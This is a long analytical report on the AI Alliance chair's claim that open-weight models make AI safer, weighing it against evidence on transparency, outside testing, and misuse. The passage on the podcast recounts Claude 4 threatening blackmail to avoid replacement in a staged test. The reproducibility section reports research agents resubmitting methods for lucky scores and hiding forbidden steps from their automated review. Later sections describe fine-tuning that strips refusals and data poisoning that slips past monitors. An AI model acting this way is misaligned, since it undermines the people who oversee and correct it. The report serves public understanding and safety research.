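# Anthony Annunziata's argument that open models make AI safer and more trustworthy

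## Who Annunziata is and what he has said about open models

Anthony J. Annunziata, a physicist by training, directs open AI innovation at IBM and chairs the AI Alliance, a coalition of companies, universities and other organisations that promotes open-source AI. In the long dispute over whether developers should let anyone download powerful AI models, he argues that openness makes AI more trustworthy. Many people who work on AI policy disagree. They think open release is dangerous because nobody can recall a model or supervise its use once copies are out, and they regard closed models as the safe option.

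The models behind chatbots consist mostly of weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it behaves. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, modify them, and run the model on their own hardware without asking permission. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and everyone else uses the model through a service run by the developer or a partner. Fortune (2023) reported that when the Alliance began in late 2023, the big technology companies that kept their models closed cited competition and safety as their reasons.

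Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples, which changes its behaviour at a small fraction of the original cost. A hospital can fine-tune an open-weight model to handle its own paperwork, but someone malicious can also use fine-tuning to stop the model from refusing harmful requests. The term "open-source AI" is harder to define, because people disagree about how much a developer has to release for a model to qualify.

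### The Alliance and IBM's interest in it

Annunziata's full title at IBM is Director of AI Open Innovation and Amplification, according to the AI Alliance's *Leadership* page. According to The AI Conference's speaker biography, *Anthony Annunziata*, he based IBM's product strategy on open technologies and led the creation of the Alliance alongside Meta.

IBM and Meta launched the Alliance on 5 December 2023 with around 50 founding members. They wanted openness to reach well beyond the models themselves: the statement of motivation in a second article, by Fortune (2023), mentions "open ways of even defining safety". OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Amazon's cloud business, Apple and Nvidia were not members, as AIwire's *The IBM-Meta AI Alliance Promotes Safe and Open AI Progress* (2023) pointed out. By September 2024 the Alliance had 117 members in 22 countries, and by July 2026 it had 205 in 29,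 according to Stony Brook University's *The Next Era of the AI Alliance*. (The count of projects is looser. The same notice mentions more than 30, while the Alliance elsewhere claims over 100.)

The AI Alliance now has two legal bodies, a nonprofit for research and open-source projects and a fee-funded industry association that also does policy advocacy. Annunziata chairs the nonprofit and sits on the association's board. When the Alliance announced the nonprofit, it named him founding co-chair alongside a representative from Meta. The current board includes nobody from Meta, although one member, the AI researcher Yann LeCun, used to work there.

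IBM has a financial interest in open models. It releases a family of them, called Granite, for free under a permissive licence, and it protects customers against intellectual-property claims when they use the models on watsonx.ai, its own AI platform, as TechRadar's *Knowledge and community* reported in December 2024. On IBM's podcast *Mixture of Experts* in June 2025, Annunziata predicted that value and profit margin will lie in the layers above models, "just like they are layers above computing hardware", according to the transcript, Learning Library's *NY Tech Week*. A company that sells those upper layers gains when models are plentiful and cheap. This interest is a reason to check his claims about safety, but it is not evidence that they are false. Companies that sell access to closed models have the opposite interest.

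### What he said in 2024 and 2025

Annunziata seems never to have published a long text on AI safety, so this report draws his position from a slide deck, a few interviews, some sentences in press releases and other people's paraphrases.

Annunziata made his bluntest statement about open models, also one of his earliest, in *Open Source AI*, his September 2024 slides for The AI Conference. The slides list five early predictions about open-source AI and how each had turned out. The second was "Open source AI is dangerous and closed models are safe," which he marked "No." He also rejected the predictions that open models would lag behind proprietary ones and that businesses would wait for the technology, law and policy to settle. He accepted that open models would lead to broad innovation around them, and on whether businesses would prefer open-source AI he wrote "Many do..."

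Taken strictly, that "No" doesn't commit him to much. The prediction combines two claims and is wrong if either one is wrong, so someone who thinks open models carry serious dangers could also answer "No" because they think closed models aren't safe either. The slide doesn't rank open models above closed ones for safety. The evidence he cited is also thin. He listed the same sources for all five predictions, mainly business surveys and reports from investors and software vendors, along with Meta's announcement of its Llama 3.1 model, about 1,900 IBM customer engagements and feedback from Alliance members. These sources can show that companies use open models and like them, but they provide very little evidence about misuse.

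Later in the deck, Annunziata named evaluation, "especially for safety", as one of three key challenges for open-source AI, along with data and domain expertise. To address domain expertise, he presented InstructLab, a project for fine-tuning models with community contributions. Contributors supply knowledge and a list of tasks, from which a "teacher" model generates millions of questions and answers. "Critic" models filter out errors, poor quality and prohibited content, and a "student" model then trains on what is left. This is probably his clearest account of how outsiders might improve an open model, and the filtering step shows that he expects some contributions to need screening.

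The next month he appeared on *FLOSS Weekly*, a podcast about free and open-source software. According to Hackaday, the conversation covered open-source AI, the Alliance and how hard it is to define "open source" for large models.

In December 2024 he spoke at IBM's research laboratory in Zurich for the Alliance's first anniversary. TechRadar paraphrased him, without quoting him directly, as explaining how IBM advocates open-source AI to secure a safe and trustworthy AI environment. In the same article, Ivan Yamschikov, a co-founder of the AI company Pleias, summed up the case for trusting closed models as "trust me bro". Mary-Anne Hartley, who leads a laboratory for health technology in poor regions, compared the risk of misuse to the risks of any new drug, which doctors weigh against its benefits.

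The June 2025 podcast is the fullest record of Annunziata's own words. Its transcript has no speaker labels, but the host, Tim Hwang, usually addresses his guests by name. The episode's best-known argument for openness came from another guest, Sarah Amos of Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for flaws. She called it naive to treat proprietary models as good and open ones as bad, and said that with open models "the whole world is a tester". She also granted that people had used open models to do harm that a closed model's guardrails might have prevented. Hwang then asked Annunziata a question about definitions, and Annunziata didn't take up her point.

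Annunziata spoke more directly about safety when Hwang asked about Claude 4, a closed model that Anthropic had just released. In a staged test by Anthropic, the model learned that it faced replacement and that the person responsible was having an affair, and it threatened to expose the affair. Annunziata said people should worry "a little bit," but not too much. He explained that developers train models on all sorts of human writing, probably including film scripts about machines that resist shutdown, so models will sometimes behave that way. He was surprised that it didn't happen more, and credited alignment work. He said that language models are statistics and next-token prediction, and that talk of having created a new life form distracts from real issues that people can engineer and test well.

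Annunziata treats safety as an engineering problem, to be solved by better data and better tests. Hwang replied that the condition about engineering things well was "doing a lot of work". He had a point, because knowing that a model predicts the next token does not tell anyone whether it will resort to blackmail when it has access to a company's email. The example also fits awkwardly with the case for openness, since Anthropic found the behaviour in its own closed model and published it, for which Amos praised the company. Annunziata agreed that developers need to be much more careful about what data goes into a model, and said the Alliance was trying to build a better body of data so that organisations could choose how strictly to screen what they train on.

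### How much a developer must release

How much outsiders can check a model depends on what its developer releases. Annunziata's 2024 slides gave a "minimum essentials" definition of an open-weight model, which included the architecture (the design of the network, without which the weights can't be used), the trained weights and documentation. With these, people should be able to study, modify, use and share the model. He expected agreement on a broader definition of open-source AI to take longer.

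The Alliance's baseline is close to his. In a statement written after March 2025, the AI Alliance asked for the weights, the source code needed to run the model, documentation and a permissive licence. It called a model with these parts "open source", where Annunziata's slide had said only "open weight". The Alliance welcomed training data and training code but did not require them. It argued that a stricter definition could discourage companies from releasing anything, and that if regulators wrote one into law, a few large firms might own all the best technology.

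People who hold the stricter view reply that weights without data are like a finished house without the blueprints, a comparison Laird makes in the podcast episode *Open Weights Is Not Open Source*. The episode also cites an analyst who examined 68 models and found that none of the downloadable ones qualified as open source. The disagreement matters for trust because someone with only the weights can test how a model behaves but can't look up what it learned from. They therefore can't easily tell whether its developer used private records or whether somebody planted harmful material in the data. Only some open models come with their training data, although TechRadar's article suggested that openness lets users see it.

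On the podcast, Annunziata said that labels matter less than whether people can understand a model, improve it, adapt it and use it "as you see fit". He thought a common definition would come eventually, but that it would take time because a trained model is partly like data, partly like software and partly unlike either. Hwang had asked about a developer that explains its safety work in detail but does not release the weights. Annunziata did not directly judge such a developer, but by his test it would help people understand the model to some extent without letting them adapt it. A drawback of the test, which he did not discuss, is that "as you see fit" also covers people who want to do harm.

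By mid-2026 Annunziata was asking for more than open weights. The AI Alliance's *The Week AI Sovereignty Became an Engineering Discipline* paraphrases him as saying at a meeting in New York that even open-weight models typically hide their training data and the process that produced them, so they aren't truly open. This doesn't strictly contradict his 2024 slides, which distinguished "open weight" from "open source", but it fits poorly with the Alliance's own baseline, which counts many of those models as open source.

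### Project Tapestry

He made that remark while presenting Project Tapestry, which the AI Alliance launched in April 2026. The project aims to let organisations in many countries train a shared open model together while each keeps its own data. In the launch announcement, Annunziata tied the project to the Alliance's founding belief that working in the open makes AI better, "more accountable, and more broadly beneficial". He called Tapestry a path to building advanced AI collaboratively "without giving up sovereignty". Sovereignty here means that a country, company or person owns its AI and decides how to use it.

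The method works in rounds. Each partner site trains a copy of the shared base model on local data and sends back only the changed weights. A central process merges the weights from the different sites into a new base model, and the next round begins. Any partner can also fine-tune the base model into a version that it owns outright. Private information can still leak even though the data stays at each site, because a model can memorise parts of its training data in its weights. Dean Wampler, the Alliance's head of technology, named this as one of the hard parts at the New York meeting.

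The first result came on 1 September 2026. Four sites, at BharatGen in India, at Monash University in Australia, in Sydney and in Virginia, trained and tuned shared models by exchanging only weights. The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* reports that halving the number of merges, with the total amount of training held constant, made the result about a third worse. The Indian site had more computing power and a better network than the Australian one, so it finished its data first and merged only a couple of its partner's updates. But when one site dropped off, the others carried on training. Frequent merging works best between sites with similar hardware and good connections, which partners on different continents often lack.

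In one failed experiment, the team trained a model further on material from a particular culture. The model's answers to surveys about values changed, but its behaviour in open-ended use did not change significantly. A buyer who relied on the survey would have trusted the model for the wrong reason. The Alliance deserves credit for publishing this result.

Tapestry is still far from its goal. The Alliance plans to build a small base model by the end of 2026 and to try to match the most capable models anywhere no earlier than summer 2027, if computing power, data and money allow. So far it has shown that exchanging weights works between a handful of sites. The headline findings cover training and cultural fit but not resistance to misuse.

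### From safety to sovereignty

In 2024, Annunziata was answering the charge that open models are dangerous, though even then he had not said much about safety. His 2026 statements are mostly about who controls AI and who keeps the value it creates. In a June 2026 release from the AI Alliance, he said that the knowledge used to build AI does not live in any one organisation, and that "the most capable and trusted AI can't either". He still talks about trust, but he now bases it more on shared ownership than on tests by outsiders.

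The AI Alliance has moved further from the subject of safety than Annunziata has. Its four takeaways from its July 2026 webinar did not include safety, and most of the recent titles on its *Blogs* page concern Tapestry or sovereign AI. But its leadership page still describes the organisation as deeply focused on making AI safe. The wider debate has also shifted. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) described the AI summit in India that February as a turn away from "AI safety" as the organising frame and towards adoption and development. IBM has a commercial reason to welcome the change, since in November 2026 it published a design for sovereign AI systems in India with BharatGen and the company NxtGen.

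Local control was part of Annunziata's case for open models before there was a project associated with it. In June 2025 he talked about start-ups in Vietnam that adapt open models to their own language and business conditions, and about African firms whose mobile products can't depend on a large model hosted far away.

Control over a model requires more than openness as Annunziata defined it in 2024. In an interview for Rediff's *This Isn't Day One Of AI; It Is Hour One* (2026), BharatGen, now Tapestry's main Indian partner, described sovereignty as secure supply, transparency about what goes into a model and the ability to repair it, and questioned whether a user of somebody else's open-weight model has these. That doubt is consistent with Annunziata's later complaint about hidden data. Control is different from safety, though. A government that owns its model can inspect it, fix it and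 keep it running when a foreign supplier withdraws, but it can also remove the safeguards. Annunziata has said a good deal about why governments should have that power, but almost nothing about what should happen if they misuse it.

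## How openness could make AI safer, and how far it has

Annunziata has never explained how he thinks openness leads to safety, as opposed to control. But his remarks, the Alliance's announcements and other advocates' arguments rely on four mechanisms: outsiders can see what went into a model, many people can search it for flaws, researchers can repeat each other's experiments, and everyone can use the same safety tools. Each has produced some results, though usually less than its advocates suggest.

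### Transparency

If a hospital can see how a developer built a model, it can reject one built carelessly, and a developer that expects this inspection has a reason to take care. How much the hospital can learn depends on what the developer publishes. With the weights, its staff can run the model on any input, record what happens inside it and fine-tune it, but they learn only about the inputs they try. Documentation describes what the developer meant to build and which tests it ran. The hospital has to take that on trust unless the developer also publishes the test code and prompts. To check what the model learned from, the hospital would need the training data.

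*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition of an annual Stanford project, scored 13 AI companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. IBM scored 95 for its open-weight model Granite 3.3, the highest score in the index's history. The average was about 41, down from 58 in 2024, although more than half of the questions were new and the researchers had made some old ones stricter. IBM was the only company to release code for training its model, and the only one whose risk tests outsiders could rerun.

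The five companies that release the weights of their main model average about 50, compared with about 35 for the eight that don't, but IBM accounts for most of the gap. Without it, the open average drops to about 39. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, three of the most influential open developers, average only 30, while Writer came second with a closed model. The top three companies all sell mainly to businesses, which may explain their scores better than openness does. Heiko Ludwig, who manages Granite's data platforms, described IBM's pitch to customers as "Here is how the sausage is made" in IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI*.

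The scores for individual topics are more informative than the totals. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta each earned 75% of the points for information about the model itself, such as its size and design, while Anthropic earned 25% and Google and OpenAI earned none. Anthropic and OpenAI did better on risks, earning 60% of the points, compared with 20% for DeepSeek and Meta and none for Alibaba. Publishing a model's weights almost unavoidably reveals its design, but doesn't require the developer to disclose which dangers it looked for.

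The public can't inspect Granite's training data, even though IBM scored 95. In its submission to the index, IBM named its data sources, including large public collections of web text and four companies that license data to it. Licensing restrictions prevent it from distributing the data itself, and only its subsidiary Red Hat and an outside auditor, Schellman, have direct access. IBM still earned the point for outside access, since one independent party is enough, and another for explaining that a contract stops it from disclosing what it pays one supplier. Those rules are defensible for an index of disclosure, but the total is not a safety grade. The score also applies to only one model, and the family has since reached version 4.2, according to IBM's *granite-4.2-30b* page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

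IBM publishes a recipe for rebuilding GneissWeb, the filtered collection of web text that it made for Granite. Few developers go that far. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none met the data requirement in the definition of open-source AI from the Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the best-known definition of open-source software. Developers can meet that requirement without releasing all their data, as long as they describe it in detail and list which parts are public or purchasable and where to get them. Full release is possible, at least with public money. Mozilla's introduction mentions a Swiss consortium that published a model's weights, data and training code.

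The Open Source Initiative warned in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) that people who have only a model's weights may be unable to fully audit or secure it. This matches Annunziata's 2026 complaint about open-weight models with hidden data, so most of today's open models support the transparency argument only in part.

TechRadar's reporter, in the article on the Alliance's first anniversary, suggested that visible training data would expose data poisoning, in which somebody plants examples in the data to give a model a harmful behaviour. Two results from late 2026 make this doubtful, even if a developer published everything. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, showed that training data can look harmless to an automated monitor and still teach a model to misbehave. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*,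 found that the effect of some examples depends on the rest of the training data, so an auditor who checks them in isolation can miss it. The article made the same claim about jailbreaks, prompts that trick a finished model into ignoring its safeguards, but attackers write those after training, so they needn't appear in the data.

Once somebody has noticed a problem with a model, investigators can search its published training data for a likely cause. If they can afford the computing power, they can also retrain the model without the suspect examples and see whether the behaviour goes away. Openness probably helps more with this kind of investigation than with finding poisoned data in advance.

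### Broad scrutiny

Sarah Amos said on the IBM podcast that the whole world tests an open model. With enough reviewers, someone is likely to find a flaw even if each reviewer would probably miss it. Suppose a model has one serious flaw, and each person who examines the model has a 1% chance of finding it, independently of everyone else. The chance that at least one of 100 reviewers finds the flaw is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. With 500 reviewers, it is about 99%.

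These numbers are only an illustration and depend heavily on the assumptions. If all 100 reviewers run the same public test, they find the same things, and their joint chance falls back to 1%. If they form ten groups of ten and everyone in a group looks in the same place, it is about 10%. Each reviewer's skill matters just as much. For a flaw that appears only under rare conditions, each reviewer's chance might be 0.01%, and then even 500 independent reviewers would find it only about 5% of the time. A closed developer with ten specialists who each have a 20% chance would find it about 89% of the time.

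Outsiders have some advantages over those ten specialists, who work for the same employer and may share its blind spots. Outsiders have less to lose from a delayed launch, and they may test things that nobody inside thought of, such as another language. For example, IBM trained Granite Guardian, a family of open models that screen text for harmful content, on English only. Researchers at the European Commission then built GuardBench, a benchmark of 40 datasets that includes questions in French, German, Italian and Spanish. Granite Guardian models took the top three places, according to IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*. This independent test revealed an unexpected strength, but the researchers could have run much the same test on a closed model through its service, so the example supports independent testing more than it supports open weights.

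The comparison with open-source software is also limited, because a model's weights are harder to understand and fix than source code. A programmer can read source code, find the line that causes a bug and replace it. A reviewer who opens the Granite model with 8 billion weights finds 8 billion numbers, with no notes on what any of them does. Reviewers mostly have to try inputs and look at the outputs, as they would with a closed model. Having the weights does help, because they can also measure the model's internal activity and run as many tests as they can afford without a provider cutting them off. But when they find a flaw, the usual fix is more training, which may change other behaviour too.

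The safety benefit of openness also depends on how many people examine each model. The Open Source Initiative cites Hugging Face figures showing that about 200 of the more than two million models on the site, or 0.01%, account for nearly half of all downloads. Downloads don't measure scrutiny, but if widely used models tend to be examined more, a few models get a great deal of scrutiny and most get very little. A company that builds on an obscure model therefore can't assume that anyone has checked it.

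Finding a flaw also doesn't help people who keep using the old copy. A closed developer can fix its service for every user at once, whereas users of an open-weight model have to replace their copy themselves. In October 2026, six months after IBM released Granite Guardian 4.1, a blogger published a tutorial that installs version 3.2 (k33g (2026), in *How to use a "guardrail" model with Mini Me*). The choice may have been reasonable, since the blog is about small models that run locally, the tutorial uses a 3-billion-weight version, and the blogger warns that it isn't a perfect detector. Older versions can stay in use for ordinary reasons like these. Wan and colleagues noted that six of the 13 companies they studied, including DeepSeek and Meta, don't disclose a system for numbering and retiring versions, so developers who build on those companies' models may also struggle to tell which version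 they have.

### Reproducibility

Scientists can check each other's results more easily on a model that stays the same. If one team reports that a certain prompt makes an open-weight model lie, another team can test the claim with the same weights, prompt and settings, even years later and even if the developer has gone out of business. With a closed service, the developer may have since retrained the model, rewritten the hidden instructions that precede each conversation, added a filter or retired that version. If the second team gets a different answer, it can't tell whether the first team was wrong or the service changed. Having the weights also allows experiments that a closed service rarely permits, such as retraining the model in several ways or recording the activity of single neurons, the small computing units that make up the network.

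Much safety research uses open models for these reasons. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, one of the larger recent studies, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents do the work of alignment researchers on small open models. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, a closed model from Anthropic. Each worked on one failure at a time, such as deception, flattering the user or giving in to jailbreaks, and looked for a training method that raised the safety scores while keeping most of the model's general ability. The agents reduced the problem across ten failures. Starting them off with ideas from human researchers didn't improve their results.

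Anthropic reports that the best method also worked on a model 4.5 times larger, and that the improvement held up in Petri, an automated audit that questions a model over several turns of conversation. The agents sometimes broke the rules by resubmitting unchanged methods to get a luckier score, building training data that imitated the test, and concealing forbidden steps from the automated review that had to approve each method. Retesting is a good defence against the first two, because a lucky score tends to vanish on a second run and a method tailored to one test tends to do badly on a different one. The team published its code and benchmarks, so other researchers can retest the methods.

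Small open models may be poor stand-ins for the most capable closed ones. The result on the larger model only partly addresses this concern, because a model 4.5 times the size of a small one is still much smaller than the largest systems. Anthropic also says that the methods may have damaged abilities nobody measured, and that it did not test whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks. The study is therefore good evidence that open models speed up safety research, but weaker evidence that the resulting methods will protect the models people worry about most.

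Even a developer of closed models sometimes needs to release an open one so that others can check its work. Anthropic released an open replication of a model from its "auditing game", a study in which researchers tried to find a hidden problem that colleagues had trained into a model. Outsiders can now practise auditing on the replica. This is a concession to the argument for openness, but it applies only to research models, not to Anthropic's commercial ones.

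Most open developers don't take full advantage of this. According to Wan and colleagues, only IBM and AI21 Labs published the code and prompts needed to rerun their tests of a model's abilities. Only IBM did so for tests of risks, and no company did so for tests of whether its safeguards work. Outsiders can design their own tests of an open-weight model and trust that it will stay the same until they finish, but they often can't confirm the developer's advertised results.

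### Shared safety tools

The Alliance and IBM also argue that openness lets everyone share the work of building safeguards. A small company that can't afford to build its own filter can download one, and when somebody improves it, everyone who updates benefits. IBM's main contribution is Granite Guardian, a model that checks another model's prompts and answers. An application sends it a user's prompt before the main model answers, or the answer before the user sees it, along with a criterion such as violence or jailbreaking. Granite Guardian returns "yes" if the text meets the criterion and "no" if it doesn't, and the application decides whether to block the text, pass it on or alert somebody.

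Granite Guardian can also check whether an answer matches its sources. In an example from IBM's documentation, a chatbot is given a text about an Andy Warhol film that Jonas Mekas first showed in July 1964, but it answers that the film premiered on 24 December 1922, the day Mekas was born. Granite Guardian compares the answer with the text and flags the date. Users can write their own criteria too, such as whether a message contains personal information, although IBM advises them to test these first.

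The newest version, 4.1, does better than version 3.3 on some tests but slightly worse on general safety, according to results listed by Ollama, a platform for running models locally. Its general safety score is 0.79, against 0.81 for the older model. These are F1 scores, which are high only if a filter catches most of the harmful text and raises few false alarms. For example, a filter that scored 0.79 by catching 79% of harmful messages, with 79% of its alarms correct, would miss about one in five harmful messages. Version 4.1 is better at spotting faulty instructions that an AI agent sends to other software (0.79 against 0.74), and much better at judging whether an answer obeyed several instructions at once (0.84 against 0.46). IBM's gains seem to be mainly in the checks businesses need for agents, rather than in blocking harmful content.

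IBM also says that it trained and tested the models only on English, so a company that relies on their good GuardBench results in other languages does so without IBM's backing. It warns that adversarial attacks may make the models misbehave. Openness makes such attacks easier to prepare, because an attacker can download the filter and test attacks on it in private until one gets through. Defenders can run the same tests and retrain the filter, but they then depend on users to install the update.

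A more basic problem is that a filter protects only people who choose to run it. It can stop a bank's chatbot from insulting customers or inventing facts, but somebody who downloads an open-weight model to do harm will leave the filter out. Granite Guardian therefore does little to address fears of deliberate misuse of open models, although it is useful to the much larger number of organisations that want their systems to behave well.

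In December 2024, the AI Alliance announced a Trust and Safety Evaluation Initiative, which was meant to classify the risks of AI systems, supply tests for each risk and package the most popular testing software together. A working group of more than 230 people from over 40 organisations had already made a guide to existing tools, including Granite Guardian and Meta's Llama Guard. Alongside the evaluation initiative, the Alliance announced an Open Trusted Data Initiative to address what it called the "murky provenance" of AI training data. Participants in the data initiative published a first draft of rules for recording where data comes from, some data-cleaning software, and a catalogue with its first few datasets.

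The two projects' plans for 2025 included a community hub where developers could choose tests and a data catalogue that covered most of the world's languages. IBM Research reports that IBM gave the Linux Foundation its Data Prep Kit, one of the cleaning tools in the data initiative, along with the GneissWeb recipe. Common Crawl, which collects web pages and takes part in the initiative, has since published GneissWeb's annotations. By mid-2026, however, the Alliance was giving most of its publicity to Tapestry. The Alliance also surveyed 100 of its members in 2024, but their answers are poor evidence that the tools prevent harm, because members of a coalition for open AI can only report what they use and want.

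All of these tools can protect closed models as well as open ones. Granite Guardian works alongside any language model, so a company can use it to check the prompts and answers that pass through a closed service. Developers of closed models also release safety tools. Anthropic, for example, published the software that its automated alignment researchers used, so that others can apply it to their own models. Somebody could therefore accept everything the Alliance says about sharing safeguards and still want the most capable models to stay closed.

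## The case for keeping the most capable models closed

Whether to publish the weights of the best models became an urgent question in Washington in July 2026. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, had just released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration considered acting against open models, and Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter urging it not to, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Anthropic did not sign the letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which begins with the history of the open-source software that now supports most of the internet.

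Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which sells access to closed models. In a post on the company's website, he responded to accusations that it wanted to ban its open competitors. He wrote that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States, and he thought it irrelevant whether that government published the weights. His second fear was that people would use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves would have serious alignment problems. He thought open models could be riskier than closed ones in these respects, because developers can hardly put guardrails on them or monitor their use, and nobody can withdraw the weights after release.

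He added that banning American businesses from using open models wouldn't reduce this risk, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He instead called for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. By that reasoning, a developer could publish the weights of any model that passed.

### Misuse

A company that runs a closed model can see what users ask, block dangerous requests and stop anyone from retraining the model. The Counterfactual's *The Open-Weight Problem* lists these three controls and points out that open models generally lack them. If somebody uses a model on their own hardware to plan a biological attack, there is typically no way to know. A cloud company that hosts an open model could watch its customers, but an attacker can go elsewhere.

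Developers train open models to refuse harmful requests, but so far that training has held up poorly when the models are modified. A team led by the University of Waterloo and the nonprofit FAR.AI built a standard set of tampering tests and could defeat the safeguards of all 21 of the popular open-weight models it tested, according to the university's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*. OpenAI had a similar result with gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) cut the model's refusals of unsafe requests to nearly 0% without making it worse at general tasks.

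Most people who want an unrestricted model don't have to do this work themselves. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), a study of 8,608 model repositories on Hugging Face, found a growing number of models modified to get around their safeguards. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, mentions hundreds of such versions of gpt-oss alone. With Kimi K3, an attacker may not need a modified version. *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American governments' AI testing institutes (UK AISI and CAISI), found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

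The programmer and blogger antirez, who wrote a reply to Amodei, suggests a different safeguard. Developers could leave dangerous branches of science out of an open model's training data, so that an attacker has no knowledge to unlock. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by filtering material on biological threats out of a language model's training data and then trying to teach it back. According to the University of Oxford (2025), the model resisted further training on up to 25,000 relevant papers, and the method held up more than ten times better than earlier ones.

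Two other results are less encouraging. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss, with no substantial effect on the model's biology scores. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. The filtered models did worse on viral proteins, as intended, but further training restored the lost ability for about $80 of computing, even in the largest model. How well filtering works therefore seems to depend on how thorough it is, what kind of model it protects and whether an attacker can get the missing data. Filtering also can't stop a user from giving the model dangerous material to read.

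Keeping models closed hasn't always prevented misuse either. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in which spies and criminals used Claude. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and took over 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa. Some criminals stole another company's access key and used it to attack further victims for about three weeks. These cases support half of Annunziata's "No" from 2024, because they show that closing a model doesn't by itself make it safe.

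But Anthropic could see these people at work, cut them off and warn the authorities. If they had run an open model on their own machines, no developer could have done any of this. The size of this advantage is hard to judge, since Anthropic can only report the misuse it finds, and in several cases it acted after the damage was done. Monitoring can also harm innocent users. Anthropic banned accounts in five cases of biological research that might have helped somebody develop a weapon, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. Volz reported in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that the company could not tell whether the research was legitimate.

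### How much models help attackers

Removing a model's safeguards matters only if the model can then help someone do harm they couldn't otherwise have done. The best evidence from a physical laboratory comes from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, which reports a randomised trial from mid-2025. The nonprofit gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a series of biology tasks. Half could use only the internet, while the others could also use the best closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the usual safety filters. Three of the tasks together represented the work needed to make a virus from scratch, although participants worked with a harmless one.

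The models made no significant difference to the main result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the trial's full write-up, reports that 5.2% of the people with AI completed all three tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it. That is about four people against five, so chance could easily have produced the difference or hidden a real benefit. Active Site estimates that AI multiplied a novice's performance by between 0.69 and 2.4. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, including growing human cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%.

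AI helped novices far more with biology tasks done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. Nearly 90% of participants said they had little trouble getting information with potentially dangerous uses, despite the models' safeguards.

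So a model can contain a great deal of biological knowledge without making its user competent in a laboratory. This is reassuring about the models of mid-2025, but the trial provides little evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026. It also tested only novices, and a trained biologist might get more out of the same advice.

In cybersecurity, attackers don't face the same gap between advice and practice, because the model can carry out much of the attack itself. UK AISI and CAISI tested models on a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, the previous best open model, and step 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models managed six and seven. In a separate test on 41 real flaws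 in browser software, K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best models achieved it on an average of 20.

The simulated network had no defenders and a built-in path for the attacker. Even so, UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended business systems on its own once somebody gives it access. The closed models scored higher, but the testers had switched off their safeguards, which ordinary users can't do. A criminal might therefore find K3 more useful than a more capable model that refuses to help.

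### What a release adds

People who defend open release often reply that a release should be judged by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and tools. If a model gives its users only information they could find in a library, keeping it closed protects nobody. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and other academics set out this test in 2024 and argued that existing research was too weak to show how much risk open models added.

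In 2025, OpenAI ran a demanding test of how much risk it would add by releasing its open model gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues played the part of a skilled attacker with millions of dollars to spend on computing and trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They compared the result with three existing open models and with OpenAI's closed model o3. The modified gpt-oss scored below o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, where it scored one point higher. On tests by SecureBio, an outside nonprofit, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than a DeepSeek model that could browse the web. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add only a little risk, and released it.

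The comparison probably overstates what gpt-oss added, because OpenAI didn't give the rival open models the same hostile training. But the method also has a flaw that better measurement won't fix. In their article on whether open models can be safe, Özcan and colleagues object that it measures each release against "a moving target". The baseline only goes up, because nobody can undo earlier releases. If every new model is 5% more dangerous than the last, each developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, yet after ten releases the danger has grown by 63%.

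A fixed limit would help, and OpenAI partly used one. It had already judged o3 to be below its own "High" danger level, at which a model would meaningfully help novices create known biological threats, and it compared gpt-oss with o3. However, OpenAI set that limit itself, and no outsider had to agree to it. Özcan and colleagues add that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability without publishing comparable tests.

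### Proliferation

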